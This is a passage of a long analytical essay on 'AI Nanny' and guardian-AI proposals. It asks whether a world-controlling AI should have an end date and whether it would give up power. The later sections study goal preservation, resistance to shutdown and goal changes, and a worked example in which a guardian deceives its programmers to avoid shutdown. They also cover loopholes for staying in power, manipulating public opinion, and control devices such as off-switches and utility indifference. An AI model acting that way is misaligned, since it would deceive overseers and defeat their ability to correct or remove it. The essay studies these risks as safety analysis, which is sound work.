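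The fourth premise is probably true if it means that a Nanny is easier to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. But Goertzel needed it to be significantly easier to build *safely*, and his case for that is much weaker. The Nanny has fewer ways to go wrong over time, but its makers would still have to get its goals right before launch, with little chance to correct them afterwards.

### Later versions

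LessWrong uses "Nanny AI" for a wider group of proposals than the one in Goertzel's 2011 essay. A Nanny might delay the Singularity for a set time (the 2011 Nanny), until certain conditions are met (the 2004 Steward), or permanently (which the 2012 abstract allows).

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed dozens of proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and did not include the AI Nanny among those they found most promising. For the medium term, they chose regulation, merging humans with machines, confining AIs, building AIs that only answer questions, and giving AIs motivational weaknesses. For the long term, they preferred AIs that learn human values or have human-like architectures. Several of their medium-term choices limit what an AI can do, whereas a Nanny must be able to act almost anywhere.

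*Narrow AI Nanny* keeps Goertzel's aim but tries to avoid this problem. It argues that people probably need a temporary way to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous superintelligence, and that only an AI able to monitor and control the whole world could provide it. But Goertzel's version "is still superintelligent, and is not easy to control". The paper therefore proposes an "AI Police", a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, programs that are good at particular tasks but have no general intelligence.

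Narrow programs would be much less likely to form plans of their own, and people could switch them off without needing their cooperation. But they could not judge whether a new AI was safe enough to take over, so humans would have to decide when the surveillance should end. Those humans would also control the most powerful police force in history, and unlike Goertzel's Nanny, they could not be programmed to give up that power.

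## Arguments for and against an end date

### What a lasting limit would cost

Goertzel gave his AI Nanny an end date because he thought a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable. He didn't argue for this at length, but his essay shows that he feared losing the future he hoped for, in which technology would transform the human mind, produce new kinds of life and intelligence, and carry them out into the universe. Under the Nanny, people would have only what Max More had called a "Surge", progress that stops short of a full Singularity.

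How much people would lose depends on how long the limit lasts. The philosopher William MacAskill gave some relevant figures in a 2018 interview, which MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collected with other remarks on the subject. MacAskill said that the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, and that stars will burn for about a hundred trillion. A delay of 10,000 years is a thousandth of 1 per cent of a billion years, whereas a permanent limit gives up everything that would have come after it. Goertzel's premise is therefore a strong reason for the limit to end at some point, but a weak reason for it to end after 200 years instead of 2,000. (People who are ill during the delay may see it differently if the guardian is holding back the technology that would cure them.)

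The best reply is that a guardian might not need to hold technology back if it restricted only what people did to one another, as Atkins expected of the Sysop. This works only for dangers the guardian can interrupt. If a new AI could outwit the guardian as soon as someone switched it on, the guardian would have to ban it in advance. A mildly superhuman Nanny would face many more dangers it could not interrupt than a Sysop would, so Goertzel had more reason than Yudkowsky to want an end date.

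### Growing up under a stronger mind

The nanny metaphor suggests another reason for an end date, that people should eventually look after themselves. But in the same essay Goertzel compared the Nanny to government. He thought people in the Stone Age had not needed a government, because there were few of them and they had few dangerous tools. Later technologies made government both necessary and possible, and he expected technology to do the same for the Nanny. This comparison supports a guardian with no end date, since few people expect to outgrow the need for government. The nanny metaphor is also limited because children grow up on a fairly predictable schedule, and nobody knows of one for civilisations.

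Yudkowsky gave a better account of what people might lose, in two essays from the winter of 2008–2009. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he discussed the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens are healthy, rich and free, and live for about 400 years. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run its ships and cities. Yudkowsky would have objected to the Minds even if they never meddled, because they can do anything important better and faster than humans can. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in the Narnia books, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He wanted people to become more intelligent at a pace that suited them, and then decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create.

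One reader replied that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, because some people will always want to seize power. Another pointed out that at least one of six billion people would want to become a Mind immediately. Either that person would overshadow everybody else, or someone would have to hold them back. So even people who want to grow up without a stronger mind nearby may need a guardian to keep stronger minds away.

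In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asked how much help people can receive and still run their own lives. Suppose an AI makes sure you have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 through your own work, so it gives you the missing $250. Although you earned nearly all of the money, your work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Yudkowsky thought an AI that gave you a flat million whatever you did would interfere with your life less, although it would give you far more. You would end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar you earned would add to your total.

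By this reasoning, a guardian that guarantees particular results takes more freedom from people than one that enforces fixed rules. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, and no "meddling gods" beyond that. People already plan around gravity and don't feel that it runs their lives. If a guardian could work the same way, people might lose less freedom in a thousand years under it than in ten years under a guardian that kept adjusting everyone's income.

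Yudkowsky noted that people may stop using their own strength if they are sure someone will rescue them, as happens to some children with large trust funds. Even a discreet guardian could weaken people's ability to prevent catastrophes in this way. After 200 years, nobody with an ordinary lifespan would have had to control a dangerous technology. An end date might give people a reason to practise, but it might also put beginners in charge overnight. A guardian could reduce this risk by handing over one problem at a time. For example, it could leave disease control to humans in year 50 and take it back if they let a plague spread.

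### Values that go out of date

In December 2001, Jeff Bone, an SL4 subscriber, told Atkins that a Friendly Sysop's concerns would rest on the values and assumptions of people alive at the time. Those people assumed that they would remain individuals, live mainly in the physical world, and care more about removing risks than about what they gave up in return. He added that someone with a stored backup might not worry much about physical death. Bone predicted that posthumans would find it all "quaint and amusing".

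Bone wrote three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and feared that worries about security would take priority over progress. He thought that "safe" was a subjective judgement and that even asking a very powerful AI to provide safety might be dangerous. Bone was answering a message in which Atkins argued that a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 per cent of the bad things. That is true if the guardian and the people it protects agree about what is bad and its rules don't cause worse problems.

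An end date limits how long outdated values can stay in force, but it doesn't depend on when people discover their mistakes. As an example of a moral mistake, MacAskill cites Aristotle, who thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery. If Aristotle's contemporaries had set up a guardian in 350 BC to enforce property rights, including rights over slaves, a 200-year term would have ended in 150 BC, when slavery was still common around the Mediterranean. The next guardian would probably have had the same instructions.

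A rule that lets people amend the guardian's instructions would therefore be a better remedy, if it worked. Coherent extrapolated volition goes further, because it is supposed to follow people's values as they develop. The end date is most useful as a backup in case these methods fail, for instance because the guardian blocks every amendment that conflicts with its old values.

### Adding up small risks

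Even a guardian with good values might go wrong eventually, as Fehlinger feared. If the yearly risk were a constant 0.01 per cent, the total risk would be about 63 per cent over 10,000 years but only about 2 per cent over Goertzel's 200 years.

Bone made an early version of this argument. He recalled an actuary's analysis that found that people who never aged, fell ill or suffered violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because of accidents. Bone said nearly everyone would be dead by age 1,200, though with a constant yearly risk, about one in seven would still be alive. He thought civilisations faced the same problem from accidents such as nearby supernovas, clouds of dark matter, and a particle accelerator experiment that destroys the vacuum of space.

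Most of these dangers would threaten people with or without a guardian. Only risks that would disappear along with the guardian count against keeping it, and people have to compare those with the risks that would return. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year, which is 18 times the guardian's risk in the example. At that rate, an unguarded world would reach a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe in about 550 years. Ord's figure is a personal judgement and could be far too high. But an end date makes people safer only if an unguarded world has become less dangerous than a guarded one.

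The guardian's own yearly risk of failure might also fall, since a Sysop would keep what Atkins called a "recipe" for each new thing it had evaluated. If the yearly risks fall fast enough that they add up to a finite total, the guardian has some chance of never failing. Otherwise failure is certain in the end, though perhaps not soon. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the total has no upper limit, but failure would take roughly 10^30 centuries to become more likely than not.

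Long service without failure is also evidence that the guardian was sound from the start. Suppose people think their guardian is equally likely to have a 0.01 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The safer kind has a 98 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, and the other kind about 13 per cent. If the guardian is still working properly after 200 years, the chance that it is the safer kind has risen from 50 to about 88 per cent. A fixed term would force people to dismiss the guardian after its record had given them good reason to trust it.

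But this works only if people would notice a failure. If a guardian could hide its faults, or if they appeared only under conditions it had not yet faced, 200 years without a visible failure would be much weaker evidence. People can also learn little from the past success of a guardian that keeps rewriting itself, since the version in charge in year 201 may be new. Nobody knows the yearly risk or how it will change, so the 10,000-year calculation is a poor argument for any particular end date. It better supports checking the guardian again whenever it makes a large change to itself.

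### The danger of handing over

A handover of power may be much more dangerous than an ordinary year under the guardian. A handover with a 2 per cent chance of disaster is about as risky as 200 more years under a guardian with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. If the new arrangement halved that yearly risk, it would take about 400 years to offset the risk of the handover.

A published date also lets everyone prepare for it. Someone who wanted to build a forbidden weapon could design it in secret and wait. Governments that suspected their rivals of doing this would want their own weapons ready for the same day. The guardian could make preparation harder by keeping the date secret, but then nobody could check that it had left on time.

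If the guardian will fail one day anyway, people are better off with a handover they have rehearsed than with one that begins when the guardian breaks down. The danger of a handover is a good reason to avoid frequent ones and to prepare carefully. It rules out a handover altogether only if people expect the guardian to last as long as they need it.

### When would people no longer need protection?

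Atkins did not expect the danger to fade. He had told Reason that the threat "increases in likelihood" as humans become more capable, and added in his reply to Sandberg that surviving nuclear weapons so far was no guarantee of surviving once six billion individuals had far greater powers. If he was right, waiting 200 years would help only if something else changed in the meantime, such as people's defences, their motives, how widely they had spread, or who protected them.

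Better defences would protect people from ordinary attacks, but they would also protect Yudkowsky's torture societies. It may be hard to know when the defences are good enough, because somebody might invent a new weapon a year later. People could be more confident at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when they can do almost everything that physics allows and few surprises remain. A guardian that bans dangerous research would delay this point. To find out whether defence eventually beats attack, it would have to run the research itself or let people run it somewhere isolated.

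Giving people less reason to attack anyone might help. One reader of Goertzel's essay suggested abundance and transparency as an alternative to the Nanny, and asked why people would blow something up when they had everything they needed. Abundance might indeed end wars over food or land. But the reader expected some people to remain dangerous because of mental illness, and proposed finding and treating them early, perhaps with portable brain scanners or from birth. Somebody would have to run that programme and make sure nobody escaped it, because if technology allows one person to kill everyone, reducing the number of would-be killers from a million to ten is not enough.

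Wide dispersal, which Sandberg favoured, means that no single disaster can reach everybody. Bone similarly thought that a civilisation living inside computers would be safer on a scattered swarm of small machines than on one machine the size of a world. Dispersal is easy to verify, unlike a change in motives, since anyone can see whether there are settlements around a hundred stars. But it does not help the victims inside a cruel settlement, and it is very hard to reverse, because a guardian that later changed its mind might never catch ships that had left at close to the speed of light.

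If there is a trusted successor, the first guardian can leave even though the danger remains. This ends one system's rule without ending guardianship, which is enough to meet Goertzel's third goal. But people then need a way to pass good behaviour from one AI to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with a version of this problem, in which the United States wants to guarantee that its AIs will never help it trample on other countries. A guarantee about one AI is not enough if that AI can help build another without it. The paper suggests that each AI should refuse to help create a successor that lacks the guarantee.

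If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, the guarantee has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty steps. According to the paper, such persistence is harder to achieve than good behaviour in a single system, which is already difficult. The paper also warns that developers often need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and that this method would deliberately make such changes harder. Someone could also use the method to lock in malicious principles. A line of trusted successors therefore has most of the risks of a single permanent guardian, as well as the risks of each handover.

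### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill later popularised the idea of a "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity works out what kind of future would be best. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and put off irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies until they had thought carefully about them. In one interview, MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested a million years. Ord guessed that centuries might be enough, and compared the period to the Renaissance, since most other parts of life would carry on.

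Goertzel wanted 200 years of protected research for much the same purpose. The long reflection has an end condition instead of a date. Ord would let people take each big step once they were confident enough about where they were heading. This condition conflicts with Sandberg's route to safety, which requires people to spread among the stars, because they would have to decide whether to go before they were safe.

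MacAskill said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AIs supply arguments and humans make the judgements, perhaps with decisions passing gradually to AIs over a very long time. Yudkowsky had expected control under coherent extrapolated volition to pass in the opposite direction, from the AI to voters, as people became wiser.

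A reader named Sanjay asked how anyone could stop individuals from acting on their own during the long reflection, and could think only of a totalitarian world government. MichaelA answered that the world would only need to prevent actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. He did not think anyone knew in detail how to do this, but he expected humanity to have found some good answers by the time it was safe enough to begin the long reflection. He may be right, but his answer assumes that humanity has already solved the problem that Yudkowsky and Goertzel wanted a guardian to solve.

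Ord noted that humanity would have to lock in a commitment to avoiding catastrophe to keep its other options open. He suggested a softer commitment that, like a constitution, would be very difficult but not impossible to overturn. By analogy, a guardian might have no end date but leave if, say, 80 per cent of people voted for it to go in two elections ten years apart. This would avoid an arbitrary date and prevent a brief panic from ending the protection, but the arrangement would still depend on the guardian obeying the vote.

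Robin Hanson criticized the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). In a forum debate, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender attributed the disagreement to values, since Hanson has no strong interest in making the distant future good by present standards. Other critics doubt that the plan would work even for people who share its aims. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or use it to find the best future.

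*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that limits on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. People often learn what they value by trying things. A reader of another essay gave the example of a student who trains for more than ten years to become a doctor, then finds in her first month of work that she hates it. She might not have learned this by thinking longer beforehand. A guardian that allows only discussion could therefore leave people no readier to govern themselves after 10,000 years than they were at the start. A better guardian would allow reversible experiments, such as new kinds of community that anyone could leave.

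In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai says he thinks lack of time to reflect is not humanity's main problem. He argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care a lot about status, and are easy to manipulate. These flaws would make them unsafe as builders or overseers of powerful AI, even if the AI did what they wanted. Dai hopes that people can continue the slow, poorly understood progress they have made over thousands of years, as long as nobody gets the power to derail it permanently.

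Ord replied that he was very sympathetic and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. Dai thought they might still disagree about the order. In Ord's book, safety comes before the reflection, whereas Dai thinks that humanity can be secure only once it has largely corrected itself, and that until then people might go badly wrong or end the process early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, a vote to dismiss the guardian is weak evidence that people are ready. But the guardian's designers would have the same flaws, so they would be poorly placed to choose a date, write an end condition or build a guardian that could be trusted to stay.

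The argument that a temporary guardian keeps humanity's options open has a similar weakness. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, pointed out that leaving decisions to later generations works best if those generations are careful and willing to change their minds. Such generations would probably have avoided most bad futures anyway. But an end date returns power to whoever is there when it arrives, even if they are fanatics.

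### Provisional arrangements in recent work

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats what should follow a period of protection as an open problem. Its research questions about the world after the immediate danger from AI has passed include how to reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction, how to avoid lock-in or authoritarian rule, and how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. The paper notes that if the United States had succeeded in a national project to build superintelligence, it could leave the last question to future AIs. Those AIs would then be guardians that decide how much to intervene.

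MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines "viatopia" as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers should head for even if they don't yet know where to go next. His provisional list of its features includes very low catastrophic risk, a wide choice of possible futures, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. This stability can limit the choice of futures, because whatever makes an arrangement hard to overturn also makes it hard to leave.

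According to *Why Viatopia is Important*, a forum post, MacAskill has also suggested that humanity could repeatedly extend a global constitutional convention as it discovered more questions to consider. This would let people delay decisions they were not ready to make. But a series of reasonable extensions could also turn a temporary arrangement into a lasting one, as Finnveden and his colleagues feared.

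MacAskill's most direct support for a time limit concerns human institutions. In *How to make the future better* (2025), he argued that major new institutions for governing superintelligence should be "explicitly temporary" and need reauthorisation. He and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They think the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough. They would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run such a project under interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. Their model is Intelsat, an international project that built a communications satellite network.

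MacAskill and Hadshar argue for a time limit because people will be much better at designing a world government after they have had longer to think about it, with AI to help them. This argument is more convincing than the nanny metaphor because it only requires people to know more than they did when they wrote the first rules, not humanity to have grown up by a certain date. MacAskill and Hadshar hold their conclusions weakly and don't claim that such a project would be desirable all things considered.

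They also suggest fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, so that no country could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But they acknowledge that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, and a country with too large a share would then have a reason to delay the renegotiation. If the old rules stayed in force when talks failed, the countries that benefited from them could keep them by refusing to agree. If the rules lapsed instead, any country that wanted to be free of the guardian could end them the same way, even if everyone else thought the danger was as great as ever.

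## Whether an AI guardian would give up its power when its term ends

Nobody has built an AI guardian, so nobody knows how one would behave at the end of its term. The evidence is indirect and comes from arguments about goal-directed systems, mathematical models of very simple agents, and tests on language models that had almost no power to give up.

Every peaceful way of dismissing a guardian, whether a fixed end date, a vote or a treaty, depends on the guardian's cooperation. People might be able to remove a weak guardian by force, but a guardian that weak would be little use against attackers they couldn't defeat themselves.

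### Why an AI would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is goal preservation, the tendency to resist changes to one's own goals, which is the main reason to expect a guardian to keep its power after its term ends.

Omohundro described an AI's goals with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a guardian scores each year of peace at 1 and each year of war at 0, and its programmers want to give it the new goal of making people rich. It expects 95 peaceful years in the next century if it keeps its present goal and 80 if it accepts the new one. It compares these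 futures using its present scores, which don't depend on wealth, so it refuses the new goal even though people would be richer under it.

Telling the guardian that its goal was a mistake would not help. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an AI may understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have a reason to stop them from changing the goal it has.

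Omohundro gave three exceptions in a talk about his paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An AI might have an unusual goal about its own goals, such as having none. It might delete part of its goals to save memory if it never expected to use that part. It might also give itself a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and reveal this desire to its enemies to deter attacks.

A real desire to leave when its term ends might help a guardian before it takes power. If other countries would fight a guardian that might stay for ever, and could inspect an AI's goals, an AI that wanted the role would have a reason to give itself this desire. It would then protect the desire like any other goal.

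The argument assumes that an AI judges its future by its present goals. An AI that judged each future by the goals it would have by then might not mind having its goals changed, and might rewrite itself to want something easy. Such an AI would be easy to remove from power, but nobody could rely on it to guard anything during its term.

A participant in *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, asked why utility functions should describe AIs any better than they describe humans. The question is fair for today's language models, but the AI Nanny has an explicit list of goals, which makes it very close to the kind of system Omohundro had in mind.

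### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel called Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but considered its arguments "mainly evolutionary". He thought they applied to an AI that had to compete for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and part of its goal would be to keep things that way for 200 years. He argued that Omohundro's premises would not apply unless somebody secretly built a rival or aliens arrived.

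Rivals do play a part in Omohundro's argument. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles, and others can exploit this. Competition therefore pushes agents towards consistent goals. However, Omohundro added that competition acts only on the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself. Goal preservation does not require competition. The guardian that refused to make people rich had no rivals, and the conflict arose because its programmers had a different plan.

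In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a single agent with no rivals in a universe divided into regions. Some actions need resources and others produce them, and the agent picks the plan that leads to the highest-scoring final state. Extra resources can't make its best plan worse, because every plan it could carry out before is still available. The agent therefore tends to take resources even from regions it doesn't care about, as long as it gains at least as much as it uses to take them.

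This result is about resources rather than goals, but control of the world is a resource in the same sense. A guardian that gives up control has fewer plans to choose from, so it will step down only if its goals give enough weight to leaving. In the model, agents also trade and cooperate only when this gains them more than force would. A company keeps its promises partly because it wants customers next year, but a guardian with no equals needs other people's future cooperation much less.

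Goertzel himself relied on the AI's goals being stable. When critics asked why the Nanny would not decide to become a dictator, he replied that the saying that power corrupts described human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. He argued that an AI built to pursue certain goals would not automatically tend to change them. That is a good answer to the critics, but if the Nanny keeps its goals even when it has no rivals, its programmers may also have trouble changing them.

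Even if goal preservation did depend on having rivals, Goertzel's reply would apply only during the Nanny's term. When the term ends, the Nanny faces a more intelligent AI, because its mandate requires it to cede control to one. Goertzel could have answered Omohundro more convincingly by pointing out that designers can counteract a drive. The mandate is an attempt to do so, and whether it succeeds depends on how the programmers write it.

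### Writing an end date into the goals

If leaving after 200 years really is one of the guardian's goals, goal preservation makes its promise to leave more reliable. A human president who has promised to retire may come to enjoy the job. The guardian would try to prevent such a change in itself because it would threaten the goal of leaving on time. It would also resist politicians who wanted to remove the deadline.

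A guardian would protect a badly written duty to leave as firmly as a well-written one. Suppose the programmers tell it to leave 200 years after its "most recent launch", because they expect to restart it a few times during testing. In year 3 they realise that it could stay for ever by restarting itself every century. If its other goals give it a reason to stay, it also has a reason to stop them from closing this loophole.

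The obvious design gives the guardian the goal of protecting people and a rule that it must leave on a certain date. The goal still covers the years after that date, so the guardian will find reasons to extend its term. Suppose it scores each safe year at 1 point and loses 100 points for breaking the rule. If it expects 1,000 more safe years by staying and 600 by leaving, staying scores 900 points and leaving scores 600, so it stays. A penalty of 500 points would make it leave, but not if it expected staying to add a million safe years.

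Even if the programmers made the rule absolute, the guardian would still want what the rule forbids. Soares and colleagues argued that adding a penalty for deception only gives an AI a reason to look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the definition of deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Omohundro imagined an AI that felt sick at the thought of changing its own code, and expected it to build other agents to run the changed code. A guardian that could not rule after year 200 might persuade people to change the law in year 199, or leave behind a network of agents to rule in its place.

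Another design avoids this temptation by giving the guardian a goal that counts only what happens before the deadline. Nothing that happens afterward affects its score, so it gains nothing by staying in power or by leaving the world in good order. If it could turn a plague that would kill a million people in year 199 into one that would kill a billion in year 201, it would do so. It would also have no reason to train successors or repair anything that would last until the deadline anyway.

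An indifferent guardian is not guaranteed to leave either. At the deadline, it scores all its options equally, including carrying on as before, so people would need a separate mechanism to shut it down. The guardian would have no reason to resist a shutdown at the deadline, but it might disable the mechanism earlier if it thought somebody would use it before then, such as in year 50.

Programmers could also make stepping down a goal in itself, as Goertzel proposed. The guardian would then look for the easiest event that counted as stepping down. If it had no other goal, it might hand over power on its first day, which the Nanny's deadline of "within 200 years" would allow. If it also had the goal of protection, it might hand over only nominally, by building a slightly more intelligent copy of itself and putting the copy in charge.

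A guardian that wants to preserve its goals may be quite willing to hand power to a successor that shares them. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can control the universe. People who want to end the guardianship would therefore have to define a handover by what they can do afterwards, for example whether they can overrule the successor and switch it off.

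I think the most promising design would combine the last two. The guardian would value protection only until the deadline. It would separately value a handover that met conditions written in advance, and outsiders would check whether the handover met them. But the guardian would have at least two goals, and its programmers would have to decide what it should do when those goals conflict.

### Two conflicts in the Nanny's goals

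Goertzel described four of the Nanny's seven goals as mandates and three as strong inhibitions. He did not rank them, and he acknowledged his sketch was highly simplified. Two pairs of goals would conflict at the end of the term.

The Nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI, but it must also block any technology that could interfere with its other goals, and a more intelligent AI is the clearest example. It can't block every such AI permanently, because ceding control is one of the goals it must protect. The most sensible reading is that it should block every smarter AI until it is ready to hand control to one.

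Under this reading, the Nanny would judge its own successor, which would also be hard to test. Goertzel wanted people to spend the 200 years learning how to create a good Singularity, but they cannot learn how a much smarter AI behaves without building one, and the Nanny would probably stop them. Even if it allowed small experiments in sealed laboratories, people could reach year 200 with a lot of theory and a successor that nobody had tested at full strength.

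If the Nanny weighs its goals against one another, it might not hand over power. Suppose handing over and four other goals are each worth 1 point, and the Nanny expects its successor to do 20 per cent worse on each of the other four. Handing over gains 1 point and loses 0.8, so the Nanny hands over. If it expects the successor to do 30 per cent worse, the loss is 1.2 points and it keeps power. The Nanny's decision could therefore change because its opinion of the successor changed, even if the successor were the same.

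The other conflict involves the Nanny's inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. After 200 years without war or disease, 80 per cent of people might well oppose handing the world to an AI they have never lived under. The Nanny would then stay in power if the inhibition outweighs the mandate, and otherwise impose a new ruler on people who do not want one.

The inhibition is also one-sided, because it applies to actions. It would prevent the Nanny from carrying out a handover that 80 per cent of people oppose. But it does not clearly require the Nanny to leave in year 150 if 80 per cent want it to, since staying may not count as an action. The inhibition would probably stop the Nanny from suppressing their protests, but the Nanny could still ignore them for another 50 years.

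A guardian with this much influence could also change what the majority wants without lying. It could publish a long, accurate report on everything that might go wrong under its successor and leave out any such report on itself. *Superintelligence 20* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who suggested a standard that would be harder to manipulate. Programmers would choose a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One participant replied that if the instruction referred to the people described in certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Davis's standard would also tie a guardian to the values of people who had been dead for centuries by the time its term ended.

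Programmers could exempt the handover from the majority test but require approval from, say, half of all voters. This would settle the order of the goals in ordinary cases, but not if voters reject every successor. For that case, the programmers would have to choose in advance whether the guardian stays for as long as people are afraid or leaves against their wishes.

### When does another extension pay?

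A guardian might ask for more time with good intentions, and people might agree. Goertzel was open to a second term. In the figures below, which are invented for illustration, a handover at the original deadline has a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and this risk halves with every 50-year extension because people use the time to prepare. Each extension carries a 0.5 per cent risk that the guardian itself goes irreparably wrong.

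| Extensions | Years added | Risk of the handover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.25% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 250 | 0.625% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 300 | 0.3125% | 3.3% |

Only the first five extensions lower the total risk. The fifth reduces the handover risk by 0.625 percentage points and adds 0.5 points of its own, while the sixth would reduce the handover risk by only about 0.3 points. As a rule of thumb, another extension lowers the total risk as long as the handover risk is more than twice the risk of the extension.

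If the guardian does the calculation, the result depends on how it estimates its own risk of going wrong. Suppose it puts that risk at 0.05 per cent per extension, a tenth of the true figure. It will then ask for eight extensions instead of five, which raises the total risk only from 3.1 to 4.0 per cent. But if it puts its own risk at zero, it will always favour another extension, because each one halves the remaining handover risk and appears to add none. After 100 extensions, or 5,000 years, the chance that it has gone wrong is about 39 per cent.

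Even a careful guardian could estimate that it poses no risk. It might notice a failing computer or a bug in its planning, but it could not easily notice a mistake in its goals, because it uses those goals to decide what counts as a mistake. Someone else should therefore estimate the risk, or the original rules should limit how often anyone can extend the guardian's term.

The example also assumes that people use the extra time well. If they put off their preparations and the handover risk stays at 20 per cent, each extension only adds danger, so the guardian should leave at once. But at every deadline, people could still hope to be better prepared in another 50 years.

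### Temporary goals and off-switches

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered giving an AI temporary goals, which he called "motivational scaffolding". As *Superintelligence 20* summarises it, programmers give a machine some initial values so that it can run and learn, then replace them with the values they really want once it has the concepts to understand those. Bostrom saw that the AI might resist the replacement, because the temporary goals are its real goals while it has them.

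He suggested keeping the AI's abilities limited until its final goals were in place. He also suggested giving it temporary goals that included letting the programmers replace any of its goals, or even the sole goal of replacing itself with a system that had a different goal. A guardian cannot use the first precaution because it must be the most powerful system in the world throughout its term. The other two depend on the programmers writing the temporary goals correctly and on a trustworthy group still holding the programmers' role two centuries later.

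Soares and colleagues studied the more general problem of building an AI that accepts correction. They called an AI "corrigible" if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not manipulate or deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least tell the programmers about them. Any new AI it creates must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to make an AI corrigible would be reason enough to abandon a project.

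Their model has three steps. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI scores points for its ordinary goal if they don't press the button, and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. Choosing that reward is difficult.

Suppose that the ordinary goal is worth 100 points and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The AI can reduce this chance to 10 per cent by deceiving them, but doing so lowers the value of the ordinary goal to 95 points. If the shutdown reward is 60 points, the AI's expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 points if it is honest and 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 points if it deceives the programmers, so it deceives them.

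In this example, the AI gains from deception whenever the reward is below 88.75 points. A reward that is too high gives the AI a reason to seek shutdown. If it could raise the chance of shutdown to 90 per cent for the same loss of points, it would do so whenever the reward was above 101.25. Soares and colleagues warned that an AI in this position might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button.

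A reward of 100 points avoids both problems, but the safe range narrows as manipulation becomes easier. If the guardian loses 0.1 points by manipulating people, rather than 5, the reward must lie between 99.775 and 100.025. A superintelligent guardian would probably find people easy to manipulate, so its makers would have to match the reward almost exactly to the value it placed on staying in power. That value would change whenever the guardian learned something new about the future.

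Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to what its supervisors did. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an indifferent AI would not, because it would receive compensation for exactly what it lost.

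Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for the switch: the AI should want to keep it working even if the AI can modify itself, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. An AI that is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed meets the last two requirements but has no particular reason to maintain the switch. After 200 years without maintenance, the switch may not work when people need it.

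A fixed end date has an advantage over a button. The AI in the model misbehaves because it can change the probability that somebody presses the button. If a guardian's term is certain to end on a given day whatever it does, there is no decision to influence, so it gains nothing by manipulating people. But the end is certain only if the guardian cannot change the date, amend the law or build another AI that the deadline does not cover, and a guardian powerful enough to control the world could probably do all three.

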